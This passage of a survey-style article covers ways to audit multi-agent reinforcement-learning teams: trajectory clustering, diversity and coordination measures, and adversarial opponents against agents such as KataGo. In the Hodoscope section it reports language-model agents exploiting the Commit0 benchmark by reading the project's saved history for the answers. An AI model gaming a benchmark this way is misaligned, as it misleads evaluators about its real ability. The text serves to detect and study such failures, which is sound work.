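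MOHBA's clusters are no better than those of the flat autoencoder, which also finds the three groups in the coordination game. The table gives tightness for 16 clusters, but with four clusters in the hill game, the flat autoencoder's are slightly tighter, scoring 0.44 against MOHBA's 0.46 (lower is tighter). The main argument for MOHBA's design is that it connects the team's behavior to each member's, which neither measure captures.

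The researchers also tested how well the joint vector alone predicts features of an episode. They sorted the hill-climbing episodes into five classes by how far apart the agents finished, then trained a small network to predict the class from the joint vector. The network was right for 54% of held-out episodes. With five classes of total reward instead, accuracy was 61%.

Random guessing would achieve 20% if the classes were equally large, so the vectors carry some of this information, but the original trajectory gives the agents' final distances exactly. Some of the errors may be near misses between neighboring classes, and a larger network might do better. Even so, the result suggests that compression can lose or obscure fairly simple facts about what a team did.

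### The hide-and-seek test

OpenAI had published hide-and-seek checkpoints labeled with the strategies they showed. Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from each of four checkpoints, labeled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defense. They then trained MOHBA on the 400 mixed trajectories without the labels. The resulting groups matched the labels well, both for the team and for individual agents, although the paper shows this in a plot and doesn't score the match.

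Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defense than ramp use was, even though ramp use directly precedes ramp defense in training. The researchers suggest this is because forts and ramp defense both keep the seekers away from the hiders. If so, the vectors reflect something about the strategies and not just how long each policy had trained.

These four strategies are the first four of the six phases that Baker and colleagues named. The test left out the last two, box surfing and the defense against it, which had surprised them. The test therefore shows that MOHBA can recover known strategies when each makes up a quarter of the data, but not that it would reveal unknown ones. The labels also describe checkpoints rather than episodes, so any small difference in behavior between two checkpoints could have separated the groups.

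A better test of discovery would mix a few box-surfing episodes into the data and give the results to someone who had never heard of box surfing.

### Grouping episodes by the policy that produced them

In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) explicitly aim to group trajectories by the policy that produced them. Their algorithm, PG-Kmeans, starts from a random grouping and trains one policy per group to imitate the trajectories in it. It then moves each trajectory to the group whose policy is most likely to take the same actions. It repeats the training and reassignment until no trajectory changes group.

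They scored the result by normalized mutual information,

NMI = 2 I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L)),

where C is the grouping, L the true policies, I the information they share and H the entropy of each. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the grouping reveals nothing about the policies.

PG-Kmeans scored at least 0.92 on six of eight single-agent datasets, but only 0.12 and 0.02 on the other two. On the dataset where it scored 0.12, the policies differed only near the start of the route, so a single imitation policy could copy all of them with little error. An autoencoder followed by k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centers, never scored above 0.10.

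Sometimes the data cannot determine which grouping is correct. In one game, four numbered balls lay in four fixed places, in a random order, and each expert always fetched the ball with its own number. The algorithm almost always learned four policies that each went to a particular place, which explains the recordings equally well. It recovered the grouping by number only if it started from a grouping that was already close to it.

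Grouping by policy is also the wrong goal if one policy produces both the wanted and the unwanted strategy. The three patrol drones share one policy, so a perfect grouping by policy would put their ordinary and bad episodes in the same group.

MOHBA can have the same problem. If the recorded state includes the wind and the vehicle that together trigger the bad pattern, its imitation of the policy can reproduce both patterns without any difference in the latent vectors. If the recorded state omits them, it doesn't determine whether a drone at the northeast corner will turn west or go back south, so the latent vectors have to encode the difference. Leaving the cause out of the recordings may therefore make the strategy easier to find.

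### How many behaviors there are

Any count of an agent's behaviors depends on the settings of the analysis. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for situations in which a trained agent did worse than a challenger, and clustered the agent's trajectories from those situations. It used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each trajectory in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The analyst then chooses a cut threshold, here a fraction of the largest merging distance, and counts the clusters at that level.

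For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, He and colleagues counted an average of 1,030 behavioral patterns at a threshold of 10%, 94 at 20% and 57 at 30%. For CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the numbers were 100, 25 and 4. The count was stable only for a simple task of driving a car up a hill, which had three or four patterns at every threshold. They point out that their method doesn't need a fixed number of clusters, but choosing the threshold has much the same effect as fixing that number.

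Measures of cluster quality don't determine the right number of clusters either. MOHBA's clusters in the hill game became tighter, from 0.46 to 0.17, as their number rose from four to 16, as one would expect when smaller clusters hold more similar episodes. Hu and colleagues could compare their clusters with the true policies and still found no consistent rule. With their second method, which uses an autoencoder, going from four to eight clusters lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.64 on a walking task but raised it from 0.18 to 0.35 on the path-following task.

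The choice of features also matters. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) studied one trained evader against five teams of three pursuers. The evader had trained with one of these teams, and the other four followed simple scripted rules. The researchers turned each of 5,000 episodes into a heat map of where the evader had been, on grids of 5 × 5, 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 squares.

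Episodes against the trained pursuers formed a clearly separate group on the coarsest grid, but on the finer grids they merged with episodes against one of the scripted teams. Sharma and colleagues chose the coarse grid partly because it separated the teams best. They could judge this because they knew which team had played in each episode, so someone looking for an unknown strategy could not choose a grid this way.

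Their analysis found that the evader played quite differently against the scripted pursuers than against the pursuers it had trained with. Against the scripted pursuers, it circled the arena at one of two distinct distances from the center. Its policy was the same in both cases, so a description based only on its training opponents would have missed this behavior.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents are harder to compare because they can describe or carry out the same action in very different words. Many methods therefore use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds millions of individual steps and groups them with k-means. A language model then names each group from a small sample. The system assigns each new step to the nearest existing group, so a new behavior can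 end up under an old name. Dar warns that old groups can distort new data, and adds that the system still needs modification to handle multi-agent systems.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for differences between groups of agents instead of behavior that is rare overall. A language model summarizes each action, and the summaries become points on a two-dimensional map. For one group g out of K, the tool computes at every point p

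Δ(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f(p) over the other K − 1 groups),

where f is the density of a group's actions. A person then reads the actions where Δ is high.

Zhong and colleagues used this approach to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark, that let agents look up the correct code in the project's saved history. Unlike the hide-and-seek test, this uncovered an unwanted strategy that was not already known. After the maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

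On another benchmark, where the same kind of exploit was already known, only 79 of one model's 4,006 actions involved reading the history. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case at the third action on average, compared with the 29th in random order. Zhong and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. HDBSCAN put the first confirmed case at the 87th action, but it beat random order on their other two datasets.

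The comparison works only if some group behaves differently. If designers compared several separately trained patrol teams that had all learned to abandon the north fence, that behavior would not stand out.

### Four bad episodes in 400

The patrol drones abandon the north fence in one episode in 1,000, so a sample of 400 episodes, the number in the hide-and-seek test, has a 67% chance of containing no example. If the designers make strong winds and vehicles more common in the simulator, the drones might abandon the fence in four of the 400 episodes. An analyst could still miss those four because of choices that may look like minor technical details.

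If the features are each drone's average speed and its distance from the fence, the bad episodes can look exactly like the other 396, and no algorithm will separate them. The average number of drones over each side works much better. An ordinary episode gives (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) for the north, east, south and west sides, including the drone at the gate, and a bad one gives (0, 1, 1, 1), so the Euclidean distance between them is 1.

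But these features would not reveal a different failure, in which the two circling drones fly side by side instead of half a lap apart. The averages would be the same, but a drone would pass each point of the fence only every two minutes.

Comparing the drones' positions moment by moment preserves their timing, but makes harmless delays look important. Suppose each side of the site has length 1 and the drones fly at constant speed. The mean squared distance between a circling drone and one that flies up and down the east side is 2/3. The mean squared distance between two ordinary patrols that start 30 seconds apart is also 2/3, so this measure cannot distinguish a bad episode from a late start.

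He and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two trajectories before comparing them. This would remove most of the effect of a late start, but aligning each drone's path separately would also hide when drones were flying side by side.

We can see the effect of the number of clusters by adding one harmless feature, flying height, to the averages for the four sides. Height varies evenly from 0 to 1 across all the episodes. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between the episodes and their cluster centers. It can either use every cluster to divide the episodes by height or reserve one for the bad episodes.

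| Number of clusters | Total if all divide by height | Total if one holds the bad episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

With two or three clusters, k-means fits the data better by scattering the bad episodes among the ordinary ones than by isolating them. Isolating them becomes the better fit at four clusters. Additional harmless features would tend to raise the number of clusters needed to isolate the bad episodes, and measuring height on a scale from 0 to 10 would make it largely outweigh the difference between the patrol patterns.

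An analyst who stopped at three clusters would probably not notice the mistake. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes having a language model name each cluster from three sampled records. Sampling three episodes from each of the three patrol clusters would miss all four bad episodes about 91% of the time.

Even with good features and enough clusters, clustering can still fail if the analyst discards small groups. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) applied HDBSCAN to the steps of language-model agents with a minimum cluster size of five, and put all unassigned steps into a single outlier group. With that minimum, four bad patrol episodes could not form their own cluster, however distinctive they were. PG-Kmeans, which trains a network for every cluster, has a related weakness. Hu and colleagues found that small clusters are especially likely to disappear during training.

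In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis*, k-means produced clusters of 58 and 37 records and three single-record clusters that the analysis "treated as negligible". *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 trajectories but discards every combination of model, task and supporting software with fewer than ten trajectories. Setting aside small groups is reasonable when studying typical behavior, but in a safety review the analyst should watch the outliers and smallest clusters first. For a set of 400 episodes, this would probably take less than a day.

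## Measuring role differences and coordination (2000 to 2026)

Clustering sorts episodes into groups, but designers often want a single number to track through training or compare between teams. Some of these numbers measure how much team members differ. Others measure how much members influence one another, or how much better an observer can predict the team's behavior from several members together than from each one alone.

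### Entropy at every threshold

Roboticists used to call a team homogeneous if all its robots behaved alike and heterogeneous if any of them differed. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, proposed a continuous scale instead. It starts from Shannon's entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random draw is. If a share pₖ of the robots belongs to group k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

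A team's entropy is 0 when every robot is in the same group and highest when the groups are equally large. It is 0.811 for a team with three robots of one kind and one of another, and 1 for a team split evenly between two kinds.

Someone still has to decide which robots count as alike, and a robot that differs slightly from the rest then counts as much as one that differs completely. Balch avoids choosing a single cutoff. Let h be the largest difference allowed between two members of one group. At h = 0, robots share a group only if they are identical, and at the largest h they all belong together. Balch clusters the robots at every value of h, computes the entropy each time and takes the area under the curve:

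S = ∫ H(h) dh.

In hierarchic social entropy, a very unusual robot stays in its own group over a wider range of h, so it adds more to the total.

Balch measures the difference between two robots by comparing the actions they would choose in each situation, weighted by how often they have met that situation. The weighting is reasonable because two robots that differ only in their reaction to blue objects act alike when there are no blue objects around. But it is a drawback in a safety review, since two robots that behave differently in only one-thousandth of their experience have a measured difference of at most 0.001.

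Balch used the plain entropy H to measure role differences in teams of four simulated robots that learned football against a fixed opponent. Each robot learned which of three behaviors to use when it was behind the ball and which to use otherwise, so there were nine possible policies. When robots earned individual rewards for scoring, all ten teams ended up with four identical forwards, so their entropy was 0, and they lost by an average of six goals to four. When teammates shared the reward, all ten teams learned a mix of forwards, goalkeepers and players that always tried to get behind the ball. These teams had an entropy of 1.5 and won by an average of six goals to four.

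More diverse teams tended to do better here, although Balch also found tasks in which uniform teams did better. An entropy of 1.5 gives very little information about how a team plays, because it applies to any team in which two robots are alike and the other two each differ from everyone else. Of the 9⁴ = 6,561 possible teams, 3,024 have this entropy, including 144 in which no robot ever heads straight for the ball.

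### The average distance between policies

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, proposed a measure for neural-network policies, which output a probability distribution over actions. They record the observations of every agent during play, feed each observation to every agent's policy, and compare the results. The distance between agents i and j is

d(i, j) = average over observations o of W₂(πᵢ(· | o), πⱼ(· | o)).

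W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. If two drones' speeds would average 3 and 5 meters per second, with the same random variation, the distance is 2. The KL divergence, which several earlier methods use, would grow without limit as that variation shrank.

System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the mean distance over all pairs in a team of n agents:

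SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over each pair once.

It has two main properties. If every pair of agents is at the same distance x, SND equals x however large the team is. And SND falls as agents duplicate one another. For n agents divided equally among c kinds, with distance x between kinds,

SND = x × n(c − 1) / (c(n − 1)).

Hierarchic social entropy differs in both cases, since it rises with each new kind of agent and does not change when agents are duplicated in the same proportions. Bettini and colleagues compared the two measures on agents that travel to assigned goals.

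| Team | Hierarchic social entropy | SND |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, each with its own goal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 agents, each with its own goal | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 agents, four for each of two goals | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Entropy is more useful for judging how many kinds of behavior a team has, and SND for judging how much two agents differ on average.

Suppose the three patrol drones each had a separate network. The two circling drones have learned identical policies, and the gate drone's policy is at distance 1 from theirs. At every threshold below 1, the drones form a group of two and a group of one, so the hierarchic social entropy is

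S = 1 × (−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓) = 0.918 bits.

(Balch's paper gives 0.811 for a two-to-one split, which is the value for a three-to-one split.) The three pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, so SND is 2/3, or 0.667. Adding a third circling drone would lower the entropy to 0.811 and SND to 0.5.

### Diversity in robot tasks and simulated football

In a task where each of four agents had a goal, the agents earned the same final reward whether their goals were all different or all the same. System Neural Diversity (SND) fell toward 0 as more agents shared a goal, so it captured a difference in behavior that the reward did not.

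In another task, a large and a small robot joined by a rigid bar had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. The robots could not observe their own sizes. With a shared policy they never got through, but with separate policies the smaller robot learned to take the smaller gap. SND fell during training even as the team improved. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots needed to differ only while lining up with the gaps.

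In a third task, two identical robots carried an off-center load through a single gap. Shared and separate policies both reached the maximum reward, but the team with separate policies performed better when the researchers added noise to the robots' observations. The difference in SND accompanied a difference in robustness that was not visible in the training reward. However, the experiment compared only two ways of training, so it doesn't establish that any team with a higher SND will be more robust.

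Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok then studied simulated football in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). They built each player's policy from a part shared by the whole team and an individual deviation, and scaled the deviations to hold System Neural Diversity (SND) at a chosen level. Teammates received the same reward and trained against opponents that followed hand-written rules.

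In two-against-two games, both players on uniform teams often chased the ball, while some diverse teams learned to pass. In the version without kicking, teams did best with diversity (SND) held at 0.2 and worse at 0.1 or 0.5. Teams with no limit on diversity beat the uniform teams but fell short of the best performance. In the five-a-side game with kicking, teams with no limit failed to learn the task.

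The goalkeeper appeared in five-a-side teams. A table of pairwise distances showed that one player differed sharply from the other four. The researchers watched recordings and saw this player wait in its own goal and block attacks. They also fed its policy its teammates' observations, and it still preferred to head for its own goal. This is better evidence of a role than the recordings alone, since a player might stand in the goal only because it was nearby. The distances helped the researchers choose which player to watch, but a player stuck in a corner might have stood out just as much.

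The goalkeeper role was emergent because nobody programmed or rewarded it. Some difference between the players was expected, since training required them to differ by a set amount, much as ROMA's extra loss terms encourage distinct roles. The informative result is that one player became a goalkeeper.

Bettini and colleagues then played their best diverse team against their best uniform team 10,000 times. Both teams had scored almost every time against the hand-written opponents. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches, had more possession and spent more time in its opponents' half. Draws were possible, so the uniform team won at most 49.4%. With 10,000 matches, the result is precise for these two teams, but a single pair is weak evidence about diverse teams in general.

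### Why a shared policy scores zero

SND compares what different agents' policies would do with the same observation. If the agents share one policy, SND is 0 whatever the team does, so Bettini and colleagues apply it only to teams with separate policies. Hierarchic social entropy is also 0 for a shared policy if it uses Balch's comparison of policies.

Many trained teams share a policy and still divide their work, as the hiders in hide-and-seek and DeepMind's humanoid footballers did. One policy was enough for the two robots with the off-center load because it could infer from their observations how the load affected each robot.

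A score of 0 therefore means that the agents would behave alike if they swapped places, though they may have quite different jobs where they are. The patrol drones share one policy, so their true scores are both 0. A designer who concluded from this that the team had no roles would overlook even the drone at the gate.

### Whether pursuers influence one another

Two agents can behave very differently without coordinating. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested for coordination directly in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018). Three pursuers chased a prey whose top speed was 25% higher than theirs, and all three earned a reward whenever any of them touched it.

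The researchers compared three teams. "Chasers" followed a fixed rule that sent them straight toward the prey, so they could not coordinate. "Spring" pursuers followed the same rule but also pulled on one another as if springs connected them, so they coordinated by design. The third team learned its behavior through reinforcement learning.

Barton and colleagues used convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology, to measure influence between pursuers. If pursuer A influences pursuer B, B's movements should contain information about A's. To estimate A's position at a given moment, the method finds other moments in the recording when B was moving similarly and uses A's positions at those moments. If the estimates improve as the method uses more of the recording, the researchers conclude that A influences B.

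Pursuers that follow the same prey move in related ways even if they ignore one another. During the test, the researchers therefore made one pursuer move like a double pendulum, swinging erratically regardless of the prey. Any trace of this motion in the other pursuers' movements should come from their response to that pursuer. The prey could still pass on some influence by dodging it, but the result for the chasers suggests that this effect was negligible.

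| Pursuers | Mean reward | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | Strong |
| Learned | 13.70 | Barely detectable |

The learned team performed by far the best, although its members had hardly any measurable influence on each other. Barton and colleagues conclude that good performance does not guarantee coordination, and their result supports this well.

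It is weaker evidence that the learned pursuers were not cooperating, because they may respond to teammates that chase the prey and ignore one that swings about aimlessly. Agents can also coordinate without responding to one another. For example, two patrol drones that start half a lap apart will keep the fence covered by flying at the same speed. Neither a causal-influence test nor counterfactual policy divergence would detect this coordination.

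*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes adding the influence measure to the training objective, to train for coordination directly instead of leaving it to emerge from the task. A high score would then be circular evidence, like ROMA's neat roles, because training rewards the quantity being measured.

### Synergy and redundancy

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *Partial information decomposition* splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

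I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either source provides alone. If two cameras film the same gate, each shows whether a vehicle is there, and the second adds nothing. Unique information comes from only one of the sources. Synergy is information that neither source provides alone but both provide together. If Y is whether two coin tosses match, seeing one coin gives no information about Y, but seeing both determines it, so all of the information (1 bit) is synergy.

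For a team, the sources can be two agents' current actions and the target their next actions. High synergy then means that an observer has to watch both agents together to predict well what they will do next.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this decomposition to groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they didn't know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

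Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all move up to 14, it is 140, so they can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, some have to keep their guess while others change theirs, for example with three staying at 13 and seven moving to 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

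Riedl recorded each guess as high or low, then calculated, for each of the 45 pairs in a group, how much synergistic information the pair's current guesses gave about their next ones. The group's score was the median over the pairs.

Short records of random guesses will appear to contain some synergy, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another reordered the rounds in short blocks, which breaks up longer patterns over time. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Riedl also subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one to correct for bias.

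By this test, 37% of groups with the plain prompt showed significant pairwise synergy, compared with 44% of those with personas and only 18% of those told to think about the other agents. A different measure, how well three agents' current guesses together predicted the group's next error, was about zero after correction for the first two prompts and clearly positive for the third. The best pair in each trio predicted the error about as well as all three agents, so Riedl concludes that the agents were aligning with the common feedback rather than forming more complex arrangements.

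The share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between prompts. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Performance rose only when both were present, and Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. This fits the example, where the agents need to agree on roughly 13 or 14 but must not all make the same choice.

The result is an association, because Riedl randomized the prompts, not synergy or redundancy. A further analysis estimated that the third prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the 95% interval ran from just below zero to 7 points.

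Riedl also tested whether agents in a group differed consistently, for example because some always guessed lower than others. With personas, 92% of groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, showed such differences. These differences were mostly of no use to the groups, and only 14% found the number. Among groups running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 77% showed consistent differences and 75% found the number.

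### The case for these measures and the trouble with estimating them

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that people call AI systems "emergent" too loosely to settle disagreements. They propose reserving the word for systems that carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome, a criterion with the advantage that a system can fail to meet it.

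Their definition of "emergent" is narrower than "produced by training without being programmed". If every member of a team learned the same exploit, the exploit would be emergent in the broader sense, but each member's behavior could give the same information about it. The team might then show no synergy, so searching for synergy would be a poor way to find this kind of unwanted strategy.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers have to choose the parts, the target, the time step and the definition of redundancy. For example, two fair coin tosses together provide 0.811 bits about a target that is 1 only when both land heads. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts that each toss provides alone, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas work through another definition that gives 0.311 bits.

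Large teams are also a problem, because the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. Riedl therefore measured pairs and trios in groups of ten, which could have missed patterns involving more agents. A second test in the same study can in principle detect synergy of any size. It measures how well the group's error predicts its own next value, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that value. Information shared among agents can be subtracted up to ten times, so a negative result is inconclusive. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although a combined test over all groups was highly significant.

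The most serious difficulty is the small amount of data. Riedl analyzed performance using only the first ten rounds, since groups that succeeded stopped playing. Ten rounds give nine transitions between rounds. Two agents that each guess high or low have four possible joint states, so a table of current against next states has 16 cells to fill from nine observations. If both agents guessed at random, the true information about their next guesses would be zero, but the uncorrected calculation would give roughly 0.7 bits out of a maximum of 2.

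Shuffling is therefore essential, but the result also depends on what the shuffled data are compared with and how finely the researcher divides the guesses. Riedl repeated the synergy test with three levels instead of two, which gives a table of 81 cells, after removing steady trends over time. Groups with the plain prompt and with personas passed, while groups told to think about the others clearly failed. When Riedl instead removed the behavior expected from agents that follow the feedback without coordinating, only the groups told to think about the others passed. Riedl considers this second comparison stricter and attributes the earlier failure to sparse data. That may be right, but the two analyses of the same 600 games gave opposite results on which prompt produces synergy.

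Measurements can also provide very little information about whether a rare strategy occurs in a given episode. The patrol drones abandon the north fence in one episode in 1,000, which gives the event an entropy of only 0.011 bits. On average, no combination of measurements can provide more information than that about whether the drones abandon the fence in an episode. The spurious 0.7 bits from the random guessers is more than 60 times as large.

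### A higher score for a worse patrol

Agents that share a policy score zero when their policies are compared, so designers can compare what the agents did in an episode instead. For each pair of patrol drones, they could calculate the share of time each drone spent over each side of the fence, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the drones divided their time identically and 1 if each stayed over a different side.

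In an ordinary episode, the circling drones each spend a quarter of their time over each side, and the gate drone spends all of its time over the south. The three distances are 0, 0.75 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.5. In a bad episode, one drone stays over the east side, one over the west and one over the south. All three distances are 1, so the mean is also 1.

The drone team's measured division of labor doubles when it abandons the north fence, so a designer who treated specialization as a sign of good teamwork would prefer the episode in which the fence is unguarded. The score correctly measures how much the drones differ, but to recognize the failure, someone has to see from the flight paths that the north side is empty and know that the designers wanted it guarded.

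## Adversarial opponents and planted strategies as tests of a description (2020 to 2026)

Readers can't tell from a description of a trained team alone what it leaves out. One way to look for omissions is to train an opponent solely to beat the team. Two professional testers played this role against the Capture the Flag agents, but a trained opponent can practice for much longer. Another way is to plant a strategy in a team and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it.

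### A blocker that wins by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. They froze one robot's policy, the "victim", and trained a new opponent against it using less than 3% as many steps as the victim's training.

Freezing the victim simplifies the problem. Suppose the opponent takes action a in state s. The next state s′ then has probability

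P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where π is the victim's policy, b is the victim's action and T describes the simulator. For the opponent, the victim is now just part of the surroundings, so any algorithm for training a single agent will do. Nobody has to look inside the victim's network. The same formula works against a whole team if π is the joint policy.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes, while the new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

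To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced its reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner beat the fallen blocker in 99% of episodes, though it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. This is good evidence that the runner fell because of what it observed.

Trying a few odd opponents would not have exposed the weakness, since a blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of episodes. The search had mixed success. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but the kneeling opponent did worse than ordinary ones against two victims from other training runs.

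Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Another blocker, then trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one had, but it won differently, by lying down and tripping the runner.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a player more capable than those clumsy robots would be safer from attack. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had previously exploited the weaknesses they found.

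KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead through continuations, using its own network to predict the replies. The attacking program looked ahead in a similar way but used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It trained only on its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. It first played against an early, weak checkpoint of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger checkpoint, and later to KataGo with longer look-ahead.

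The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, enough for KataGo to play well beyond human strength. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

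A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The attack therefore produced a description that people could use. But it didn't apply to every checkpoint. An attacker that beat the latest network also beat one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did poorly against an even earlier one.

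### Defenses that stopped only the known attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but with further training its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses.

| Defense | How a newly trained attacker won | Look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
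|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on more such positions, May 2024 network | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by a separately trained opponent | A long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
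| A different type of network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 steps. Defending against a fixed attack was easy, but none of the tested defenses withstood a new one.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a human can easily learn to handle once someone has explained it. A person who reads "the program misjudges rings" would expect practice on rings to fix the problem. The programs evidently learned something narrower, so even an accurate description of a weakness can mislead readers about what would fix it.

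### Searching for situations a football team handles badly

An opponent can exploit only the situations that come up in its games. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for situations directly, using a method called MADRID. They tested it on TiZero, which had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days. TiZero controlled ten players, and the goalkeeper was scripted. In ordinary matches, it had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin.

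A situation consists of starting positions for the ball and 20 players. MADRID divides the pitch into a grid of 160 cells, sorts situations by the cell where the ball starts, and keeps a separate grid for each of 51 reference policies. The reference policies are 48 earlier checkpoints of TiZero and three simple bots supplied with the game.

The search repeatedly picks a stored situation, shifts the ball and players slightly at random, and measures TiZero's regret there:

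regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is the average result of a short game between A and B, counting 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. Regret is V(reference policy, TiZero) minus V(TiZero, TiZero). If the reference policy scores against TiZero in three of four games, the fourth is goalless, and TiZero playing itself produces no goals, the regret is 0.75. A changed situation replaces the one already in its cell if its regret is higher. Because each cell keeps its own worst case, the search doesn't converge on a single weakness.

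In random situations, average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the situations MADRID collected, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero.

Watching the worst cases showed that TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into their own goal under no pressure. They always sprinted, and they struggled to take the ball from a slow-moving opponent. Near the opponents' goal, they shot from narrow angles or kept the ball when a teammate was better placed.

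The sprinting and the reluctance to pass are regular habits that a good description of the team should include. The individual regret figures are less reliable. Each is an average of only four repetitions, and the search keeps the highest of many such averages, so some are probably high by luck. The search also chooses where the players start, and some of these arrangements might never occur in a real match.

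In a newer search, He and colleagues (2026) set a challenger against a trained agent. The challenger learned from the records of earlier tests for crashes, so it needed no stored opponents or checkpoints. It earned more reward than the agent in an average of 2,518 cases in each of five environments. These are single-agent tasks, and the count includes any shortfall in reward, however small, so most of the cases may well be unimportant.

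### When a search finds nothing

A failure found by a search proves that an agent has a weakness, however many games the agent has played well. KataGo, for example, can be beaten by a trick that an amateur could learn. If a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the searcher is at finding them.

He and colleagues write that a challenger's failure to outperform the agent under test (AUT) "validates that the AUT is already near-optimal". This conclusion is too strong, because the challenger may be weak.

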